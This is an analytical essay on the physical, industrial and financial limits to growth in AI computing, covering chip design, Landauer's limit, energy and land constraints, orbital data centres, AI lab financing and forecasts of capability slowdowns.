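AI already helps engineers design chips, but the published gains are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which arranges the blocks of a chip, shortened the wiring in parts of one generation of Google's AI chips by about 6% compared with human layouts. Outside researchers have disputed how much better its method is than commercial tools. Nvidia researchers used AI to design adders (circuits that add numbers) that took up 25% less area at the same speed. Adders are only a small part of a chip, so the whole chip shrank by much less.

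Newer agents can probably find larger improvements. Designers will need them because part of the past gain came from cutting the precision of arithmetic from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room to cut it further.

Even if AI could design a chip instantly, manufacturing it would take time. Suppose engineers need two rounds of test chips before full production, and each of the three batches takes 16 weeks. The first product would ship after 48 weeks, plus time for testing. If the whole project would normally take 30 months, 18 of them for design, AI could cut it to about 12 months. New chips wouldn't necessarily come out more often, because Nvidia already runs several projects in parallel and releases a new generation about once a year.

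A better chip spreads quickly once it reaches production. The total stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, so about 62% of it is less than a year old. If a new design doubled the work done by every chip sold that year, the stock would grow 4.2-fold instead. But the extra speed would help little if each chip also needed twice as much HBM, because the memory supply would still limit how many chips TSMC could finish.

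Software can relieve a memory shortage much sooner, because it works on chips that companies already own. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Savings in memory could matter more. If AI researchers halved the size of each agent's cache, the GB300 chip in the earlier example could hold 476 agents instead of 238, and the company could install the change within days.

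## The physical ceiling on computing, and how fast industry could approach it

Software and chips can't keep improving forever. The best-known physical limit comes from the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. Today's chips are millions of times less efficient than this limit allows, but they will run into other obstacles before they reach it.

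### The energy needed to erase a bit

A computer erases information when two different starting states lead to the same result. For example, after it resets a bit to 0, nobody can tell whether the bit was 0 or 1 before. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains that the laws of motion never merge two physical states into one, so the distinction between them has to move somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat.

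To calculate the minimum, imagine storing a bit as a single gas molecule in a box of volume *V*. The molecule is in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. You can reset the bit without looking by pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. When the volume is *v*, the molecule pushes back with an average pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If you push very slowly, the work is

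*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v* from *V*/2 to *V* = *kT* ln 2.

The molecule's average energy stays the same at a fixed temperature, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list energies of 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules for switching a single logic gate, which is about 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer minimum. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, write that modern computers use a billion times the minimum, which looks too high for a single gate. Much of the excess comes from chips storing bits as electric charge on tiny capacitors. According to *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*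 (2026), discharging those capacitors is the main reason that erasure in ordinary chips uses so much energy.

### Operations per joule

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit to estimate a ceiling on computing efficiency. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing the limit of 3 × 10²⁰ bits erased per joule by ten gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today.

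Today's figure is about right for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs can perform 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. The same site can perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10¹² with 16-bit numbers. These are peak speeds, and real jobs usually achieve much less. The ceiling is about four million times above the peak of the best current hardware at 8 bits.

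Forethought's ceiling assumes that each operation erases only ten bits, which is optimistic. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very economical 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation. That number grows roughly with the square of the precision, so an 8-bit multiplier would switch about 120. If each switch erased a bit, the ceiling would be about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, a tenth of Forethought's. Reaching Forethought's figure would require circuits that keep information through the intermediate steps, which ordinary circuits don't do.

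### The limit of ordinary chips

Almost all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, and Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient it could become. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *c* × *L* × *M* × *V*².

Here *Q* is the energy per switch and *N* is the number of switches. For the wires, *c* is the capacitance per metre, *L* the average length, *M* the number of wires the chip charges and *V* the voltage. Each switch needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, because otherwise random thermal motion would flip bits. The wires matter because they have not improved as much as the transistors. Shrinking a wire hardly changes its capacitance per metre, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

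Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. The 16-bit limit is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Nvidia's Rubin has since closed part of that gap. The 16-bit limit is about 180 times the efficiency Nvidia gives for a whole Rubin site, but that figure includes the energy used by cooling and other equipment. For the chip alone, which is the basis of the H100 comparison, the remaining gap is less than 180-fold.

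Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) is more pessimistic, putting conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their ultimate limits. The two estimates differ partly because Sandia's covers the energy of the basic devices, while Ho and colleagues also allow for simpler circuits and shorter wires. Sandia's slides also argue for running CMOS circuits reversibly, which may have encouraged a pessimistic view of conventional circuits.

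Epoch AI measures efficiency improving by 40% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take seven years and a 200-fold gain 16. Even a ceiling of 200-fold would still allow enormous training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the CMOS limit, using a year of the world's energy, would perform about 10³⁵ operations, ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training took.

### Computing without erasing

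A reversible computer avoids Landauer's limit by never merging two states. For example, it can add *x* to *y* and keep *x*, because subtracting *x* recovers the original *y*. Bennett explains that a computer can do any deterministic computation reversibly if it saves a copy of its input.

The hardware also has to recover its electrical energy instead of turning it into heat. It does this by moving charge gradually in and out of the circuit, a method known as adiabatic logic. Yin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *High-Performance Low-Power Adiabatic Systolic Array Design in Advanced FinFET Nodes*, give the loss in each cycle as

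*E* = 2*CV*² × *RC*/*t*,

where *R* is the resistance, *C* the capacitance and *t* the time the charge takes to move. Taking twice as long halves the loss. An ordinary circuit saves energy whenever a bit stays the same, so the adiabatic version wins only if *t* is longer than 4*RC* divided by the fraction of bits that change. If 10% of bits change, *t* has to be more than 40 times *RC*.

That used to require very slow chips, but *RC* is now only a few trillionths of a second. In a simulation by Yin and colleagues, a small adiabatic multiplier array running at a billion cycles per second used 36% less power than an ordinary one, including the supporting circuits. Ice River, a physical test chip from the start-up Vaire Computing, drew around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. These savings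 are far below the thousandfold gains that reversible computing might eventually allow. The extra circuitry needed to undo each step also uses energy, and the design tool *RENESIS* (2026) weighs this overhead against the saving.

Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising application, because a company can split AI work among many slow chips. At present, however, this would cost more than it saves. Suppose electricity accounts for $7 of every $100 spent on computing. Replacing every chip with two half-speed chips would cut the electricity cost from $7 to $3.50 but raise the other costs from $93 to $186. Denser packing and simpler cooling could recover some of the added cost. Using more, slower chips makes much more sense if chips become very cheap or if nobody can supply more energy, as would be the case for an industry near its energy ceiling.

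### Forethought's room for growth

Forethought estimates how far each of the three feedback loops could raise effective compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the gains.

| Source of growth | How Forethought estimates it | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match human learning, plus 4 to 10 beyond it | about 12 |
| Chip technology | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule against 10¹³ | about 6 |
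| Chip production, energy on Earth | AI's share of electricity × 100, energy capture × 3,000 | about 5 |
| Chip production, whole output of the Sun | a further billionfold | about 9 |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the Sun.

The software estimate is the weakest. A person's brain is assumed to perform about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought projects 10²⁹ for training GPT-6, and that gap gives the first five orders of magnitude. The other four to ten come from a judgement that better data and algorithms could beat the brain by a wide margin.

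Both starting figures are uncertain. The lifetime figure corresponds to 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which uses the same rate for the brain, notes that the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The projection for GPT-6 also looks too high. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which would put a model released in late 2026 below 10²⁸. This correction alone would shrink the gap by an order of magnitude. An error of this size hardly matters for the next few years, but it makes the 12 more of a guess than a limit.

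The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, or roughly one part in two billion. Capturing the rest would mean surrounding the Sun with collectors, so the Sun's total output is of little use for forecasting.

### Three thousand times more energy

The estimate for energy on Earth is easier to test, and its starting figure is already out of date. Forethought assumed that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could reach 10–30%, a 100-fold increase. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would use about 0.9% if it ran continuously. Reaching 10–30% from there would require an increase of only about 11 to 33 times.

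The second part, a 3,000-fold increase in energy capture, is unrealistic given how much sunlight reaches Earth's surface. World energy use of all kinds averages about 16 terawatts, the figure Ho and colleagues use, so 3,000 times as much is 48,000 terawatts. About 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the ground and oceans, so panels that convert 20% of it would produce 18,000 terawatts if they covered the entire planet. If the 3,000-fold increase applies only to electricity, the target is about 10,000 terawatts, and panels would have to cover more than half of Earth's surface, almost twice its land area.

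A still very ambitious plan might cover 5% of the land with solar panels, an area about the size of Australia. At average sunlight, they would yield about 260 terawatts, or 76 times today's electricity generation. If AI used 30% of that, its power supply would be about 2,600 times its 2025 level of 30 gigawatts. That leaves room for about 3.4 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth instead of five, although panels at sea or in the sunniest deserts could raise this limit.

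Waste heat sets another limit, because data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that solar power mostly redirects energy that Earth would have absorbed anyway, while fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat. Solar power still adds some heat when dark panels cover pale sand, because they absorb more sunlight than the sand would.

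The size of the effect can be estimated because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface. Producing 10,000 terawatts from nuclear power would add 20 watts per square metre, and Earth would have to warm by about 5°C to radiate it away. For 48,000 terawatts, the warming would be about 22°C. Neither figure includes feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming. But 260 terawatts would add only about 0.1°C before feedbacks, so land would probably run short before heat became the main concern.

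Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become the ultimate bottleneck "of the coming decades" if computing keeps growing exponentially. Their forecast depends heavily on that condition, because AI's power use would have to keep growing 1.9-fold a year for another 14 years to reach even 260 terawatts.

### Factories that build factories

AI can grow that quickly only while it is a small part of the economy. Its data centres take power, steel and workers from much larger industries. If AI's power use kept growing 1.9-fold a year from 0.9% of the world's electricity, it would reach 10% in less than four years and 30% in a little over five. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the electricity supply.

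Some writers expect AI to remove this restriction by causing an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Today, a company that builds twice as many factories can't staff them. If robots could do all the work, growth would be limited only by how quickly the machines could build more of themselves.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast every industry could expand, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvests everything. Under these assumptions, physical output would double about once a year.

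In the more technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the central growth rate is 0.79 a year with factories running almost around the clock. Every $100 of capital then produces new capital at a rate of $79 a year, after replacing what wears out. The doubling time is ln 2/0.79 years, or about ten and a half months.

The cost of robots hardly affects how quickly the economy could double. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30 an hour of human work would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in a little over two years at the rate factories run today. A cruder check gives a similar figure. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would take around two years to replace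 their own value.

These figures describe an economy that already consists mostly of mines, power stations and machine shops. Today's economy mainly serves consumers, and Binder expects switching to the industrial one to take several years. During the switch, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. People would also want to consume some of the output. If they consumed half, each doubling would take 20 months.

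Nobody has observed growth like this, so the evidence consists of accounting data and an assumption that robots can do every job. The assumption is weaker than the data. Binder argues that it wouldn't matter much if robots lacked a few skills, because if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. But the displaced workers would have to learn the remaining jobs and move to the new factories.

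### Ore, permits and missing parts

Poorer ores would slow this growth only slightly. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year and add about a week to each doubling.

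Energy is a more serious problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. It calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other industries. The slowest industry limits how fast all the others can grow.

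Delays in construction and permits do more damage here than they would in an ordinary boom. A fixed delay in new power sets the AI industry back only once. A late factory in a self-reproducing economy also fails to build the next factories, so the growth rate itself falls. If new capital starts work *τ* years after the economy produces it, the growth rate *r* satisfies

*r* = 0.79 × e^(−*rτ*),

because this year's new capital comes from the smaller economy of *τ* years ago.

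| Delay for all new capital | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 5 years | 35 months |

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so the second row is physically possible for some factories. The third row is more typical once planning and permits are included, and major grid works can take longer than the fourth. Binder expects competition to shorten the political delays, because a state that blocked automated factories would see a neighbour grow rich from them. Competition is a good reason to doubt that regulation would stop the process everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect it to be fast, since developers still wait years for grid connections despite intense competition for data centres.

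The calculation is least reliable for specialised parts. The tables can show that the economy needs more machinery, but not that every EUV machine has to come from ASML. Readers of the technical version objected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the real bottleneck. Its author replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, and that expanding the chip sector could make up for its long lead times. He conceded, though, that the shortage might be hidden inside a larger sector. The reply holds for a planned economy that has already been growing for years. But at the start, when robots and data centres both need chips from the same few factories, spending more doesn't produce EUV machines any sooner.

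If these delays kept the doubling time near two years, supplying AI with 2,600 times as much power would take about 23 years, plus the start-up period. With Binder's one-year doubling, it would take about 11 years. Even in an industrial explosion, the energy ceiling is therefore many years away.

### Data centres in orbit

Moving data centres into space would avoid the limits on land and waste heat, and much of the queue for grid power. In an orbit that stays in sunlight, each square metre of panel receives about 1,360 watts. At 25% efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about three square kilometres of panels. The same area on the ground, with average sunlight and 20% efficiency, would supply about a tenth of a gigawatt.

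Cooling a satellite is hard, even though space is cold, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. The satellite has to radiate it instead. A two-sided radiator at 27°C gives off roughly 830 watts per square metre, so getting rid of a gigawatt takes about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Hotter radiators can be smaller, because radiation rises steeply with temperature, but the chips then have to run hotter too.

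The cost of putting a data centre in orbit depends on its weight. If engineers could build the panels, radiators and computers at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is an optimistic guess, a gigawatt system would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it at $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the list price of a full Falcon Heavy rocket, would cost $15 billion. An on-site gas plant for a gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion. Launch prices would have to fall below $500 per kilogram to match that, and even then no money would be left for the panels. The gas plant also needs fuel, but a satellite operator has to replace the whole system when it wears out, because sending someone to repair it would cost too much.

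Zhu and Zhu warn that rockets also release heat, which an orbital data centre would have to "save" over its lifetime. This is a small concern. A rocket that burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes releases about 500 million joules per kilogram of cargo. A data centre weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt would take about two months to consume as much energy as its launch released.

In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying only one H100. Google announced plans that month to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and suggested that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching the hypothetical gigawatt would cost $2 billion. Its owner would still need about 400,000 Rubin GPUs from the same factories that supply data centres on the ground.

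## Who finances the computing, and how long spending can grow

Money could limit the growth of computing long before energy does. In 2025 the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment (buildings, servers and other long-lived equipment). The IEA expects this to rise a further 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Even they can't pay for all the planned data centres from their own funds, so the IEA expects the pace of construction to depend partly on investor sentiment.

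### From customers to chip makers

A business that uses Claude pays Anthropic, which pays cloud companies such as Amazon and Google for computing. The cloud companies pay Nvidia for chips, builders for data centres and utilities for power. Investors and lenders put in money along the way, because companies have to buy the chips before any customer pays to use them.

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in autumn 2026, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its operating costs were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing bought years ahead.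 Another $2 billion of the costs was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

Customers covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs, a larger share than the usual view of AI laboratories would suggest. In September, Cunningham and colleagues described the laboratories' budgets as financed largely by investors' expectations. But Anthropic also has about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments outside that total.

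The timing of these payments matters more than their total. Only $70 billion is due in the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is close to the $68 billion in revenue that Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. If the other $825 billion fell due evenly over nine years, it would come to $92 billion a year, which modest sales growth would cover. Over five years, it would come to $165 billion a year, and sales would have to more than double just to pay for computing.

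Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money and the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit that Anthropic had in September would together cover next year's commitments three times over. The sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annual sales at the third-quarter rate. One investment manager quoted in Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) found this "too rich for our tastes".

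Some of Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) lists $8 billion that Amazon invested between 2023 and 2025, an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing. Part of Amazon's money can come back to it as sales. Suppliers commonly use such arrangements to help a customer grow, but if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose money on both its investment and the capacity it built.

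Much of the money goes to Nvidia. In November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion, or about 56% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. If its costs stayed the same, Nvidia could halve its prices and still make a small profit. If AI companies had less to spend, cheaper chips could therefore make up for part of the shortfall.

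### Who loses if demand disappoints

Shareholders would be the first to lose money if the spending did not pay off. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined annual free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to -$42.4 billion.

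Investors have already shown some nervousness about AI spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% on one day in October, losing $500 billion in value. Weak growth in the search business was one reason, so AI spending doesn't explain the whole fall. A pension fund with 4% of its assets in Alphabet would have lost about 0.5% of its value that day.

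Profits could also turn out lower than they look now if servers are replaced sooner than companies expect, because companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. Google assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65% of its infrastructure spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume four. If the same 65% share applied to the whole $700 billion of 2026 spending, this equipment would cost $76 billion a year over six years or $114 billion a year over four.

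Lenders usually lose money only after shareholders do, but repayment of some newer loans depends heavily on the value of the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal, unconfirmed at the time, in which a company created for the purpose would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would be left with used chips that fewer people wanted. Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, would reportedly cover part of any shortfall in resale value for the safer loans, but not for the riskiest $4.5 billion.

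Deals like this make it hard to tell who carries the risk. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* notes that deals between AI companies are becoming more complex. Pension funds can be exposed through shares, bonds and stakes in private funds at the same time. capefearadvisors found one investment fund with about 18% of its assets in Anthropic.

Data-centre owners risk losing a tenant they cannot easily replace. Meta will own only 20% of two sites in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will start leasing them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors have to supply the remaining $33 billion or so. They will do well if Meta stays for decades, but a half-empty building designed for AI chips and far from a large city would be hard to let to anyone else. Utilities that build power stations for such sites face a similar risk, and may try to pass it on to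 their other customers.

The Arab News opinion piece *The AI bubble’s shaky math* argues that data centres raise borrowing costs for everyone, including people with no stake in AI, because they compete with housing, clean energy and governments for the same savings. The effect is probably still small worldwide, but it would grow with the industry's share of total investment.

The economist Servaas Storm argued in December 2025 that a crash is unavoidable because revenue will never justify the $5 trillion of data centres planned for 2026 to 2030. Anthropic's sales have since grown much faster than his argument would suggest, and Microsoft reported in October that demand for its computing still exceeded supply. This does not show that the whole $5 trillion will pay off. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when price cuts and discounts reduced its sales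 by about $600 million.

The chips would still be usable after a crash, just as railways and fibre-optic cables stayed in use after their investors lost money. Cheap second-hand computing could even help some researchers for a few years. But AI chips age quickly, so a long slump would leave research with old hardware and little new to replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies could sharply cut their investment if revenue disappoints, and that progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

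### When spending would reach 5% of world output

Even without a crash, spending can't grow by 75% a year for long. Suppose that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation. Capital spending of $700 billion is then about 0.58% of output. If it grows at a yearly rate *s*, it reaches a share *p* after

*t* = ln(*p* / 0.58%) / ln((1 + *s*) / 1.05) years.

The table uses four recent growth rates. The highest is Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for spending on AI computing in the United States. The lowest follows from Wachter and Wachter's estimate that five companies' capital spending will rise from $755 billion in 2026 to $1,090 billion in 2027.

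| Growth in spending | Years from 2026 to 5% of world output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 144% a year (AI computing, 2024–25) | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 84% (four companies, third quarter of 2026) | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 75% (largest companies, 2026) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 44% (five companies, estimate for 2027) | 6.8 | 9.0 |

If spending grows 75% a year, it would reach 5% of world output in 2030 and 10% about a year and a half later. Because growth is so fast, doubling the limit adds little time, and the starting level of spending also matters little. The starting figures include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and leave out smaller firms and Chinese companies, but an error of 20% would move the dates by only four or five months at this growth rate.

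No physical limit holds spending to 5% or 10% of world output. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so 10% would take about two-fifths of all investment away from housing, roads and every other industry. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' 2026 spending at 2.4% of American GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. Some of that money goes abroad, so the companies' spending within the United States is a smaller share of GDP.

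The harder question is whether AI could earn enough. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return, so every $100 of equipment has to earn $40 a year after running costs. If spending reached $7.4 trillion in 2030, or 5% of world output, the industry would own about $13 trillion of equipment and need to earn $5.2 trillion a year from it. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), so AI companies would need income equal to about a tenth of the world's wages within four years. That might be possible if AI can do most office work by then, but it looks out of reach if AI mainly helps people work a little faster.

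Computing would keep growing after spending levelled off. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, each dollar bought about 28% more computing capacity every year. If spending grew only as fast as world output, the amount of new computing would rise by about 35% a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost eight years, compared with two and a half at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

### Longer waits and smaller steps

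Growth could slow well before spending reaches such a large share of output, for two reasons Epoch AI gave in 2025. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so they will probably pay for a tenfold increase and look at the results before deciding on the next. Each increase also takes longer than the last, because the larger a laboratory's order, the more has to be built before it can be filled.

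| Investment in computing | What the laboratory has to wait for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

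Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait for it. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

A five-year delay looks too long. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold steps. If the first step adds one year and the second adds two, the total delay is about three years. Epoch AI also concedes that the waits might grow by only a few months with each step.

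Events since then support the argument about construction delays better than the argument that companies would wait to see results. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with new capacity, even though it had customers waiting. Epoch AI had predicted this kind of delay. But companies haven't waited for results before promising more. Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times what it has to pay in the next year, and Google has $924 billion in future purchase commitments. These promises let suppliers start building early, which shortens the wait but makes a mistake much more expensive.

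Growth in training compute could also slow because runs may not get much longer. Longer runs accounted for part of the past growth, but Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, argued in 2025 that their length had nearly reached its limit. If a laboratory trained a model for a year, its rivals would release better ones in the meantime. Without longer runs, Sevilla and Edelman expected the compute in the largest runs to grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year instead of fivefold. Companies could keep up the old rate for a year or two by using whole data centres for a single run, leaving less computing for experiments and customers.

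### A forecast of seven years' delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown would matter. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, at success rates of both 50% and 80%. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*,

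where *E* is experiment compute. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Efficiency can then keep growing at a steady rate only if experiment compute grows too, and its growth rate settles at *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. If training and experiment compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is simply proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halve one and the other halves.

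OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in the press, imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Including those plans in the forecasting model moves the projected date when AI completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that higher standard later and more of the progress toward it happens during the slowdown.

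The formula for *A* has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input that matters to algorithmic progress, and they acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion. In their model, adding a million AI researchers would not speed up progress without more compute for experiments. The forecast can't be used as evidence that limited compute would stop such an explosion, because that assumption is built into it.

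Their main test compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate. That supports the link between compute and ability, but it doesn't show what makes algorithms improve either, because the models within each family used the same algorithms.

METR's newer results don't fit the forecast well. Whitfill and colleagues assumed at the start that the time horizon doubled every seven months. By November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues, it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models completed tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings beyond that. At the new pace, models would reach it in the autumn of 2027. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, they would reach it by the middle of 2028,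 before OpenAI's planned slowdown had much effect.

The newer figure covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, so AI may take longer to manage messier one-month tasks. METR also changed its set of tasks, and the 80% standard is further away. Still, the gap is large. In the original data, OpenAI's research compute and its time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. For compute alone to explain the new pace, research compute would have to grow about tenfold a year, whereas the world's total AI computing grew 2.6-fold. Laboratories may have moved a larger share of their chips into research, or new training methods may have given a one-off boost. Help from AI researchers, which the model leaves out, is another possible explanation.

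A slowdown in compute could still delay harder milestones by several years, but it would start from a faster trend than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

### Whether AI could raise the limit itself

All the dates for 5% and 10% assume that the world economy keeps growing at its usual pace. If AI made it grow much faster, companies could spend more without taking a larger share of it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states that exponential growth in compute can last only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

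Wachter and Wachter tried to infer from companies' spending how much growth they expect. They estimate that the five largest spenders owned about $620 billion of equipment before the boom and will invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. After allowing for equipment that wears out, this would make their stock about 2.7 times as large. A company would want that much equipment only if its AI business had become about 2.7 times as productive, so managers must expect a gain of about that size if they aren't wasting money.

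That gain alone would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If both jumps occur, the addition rises to 58 points, and AI makes up 39% of the economy.

The method measures managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that telecommunications companies made similar bets in the 1990s and lost. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which only one can do. The 50% chance expresses complete uncertainty, so the 58 points illustrate what two more breakthroughs would mean.

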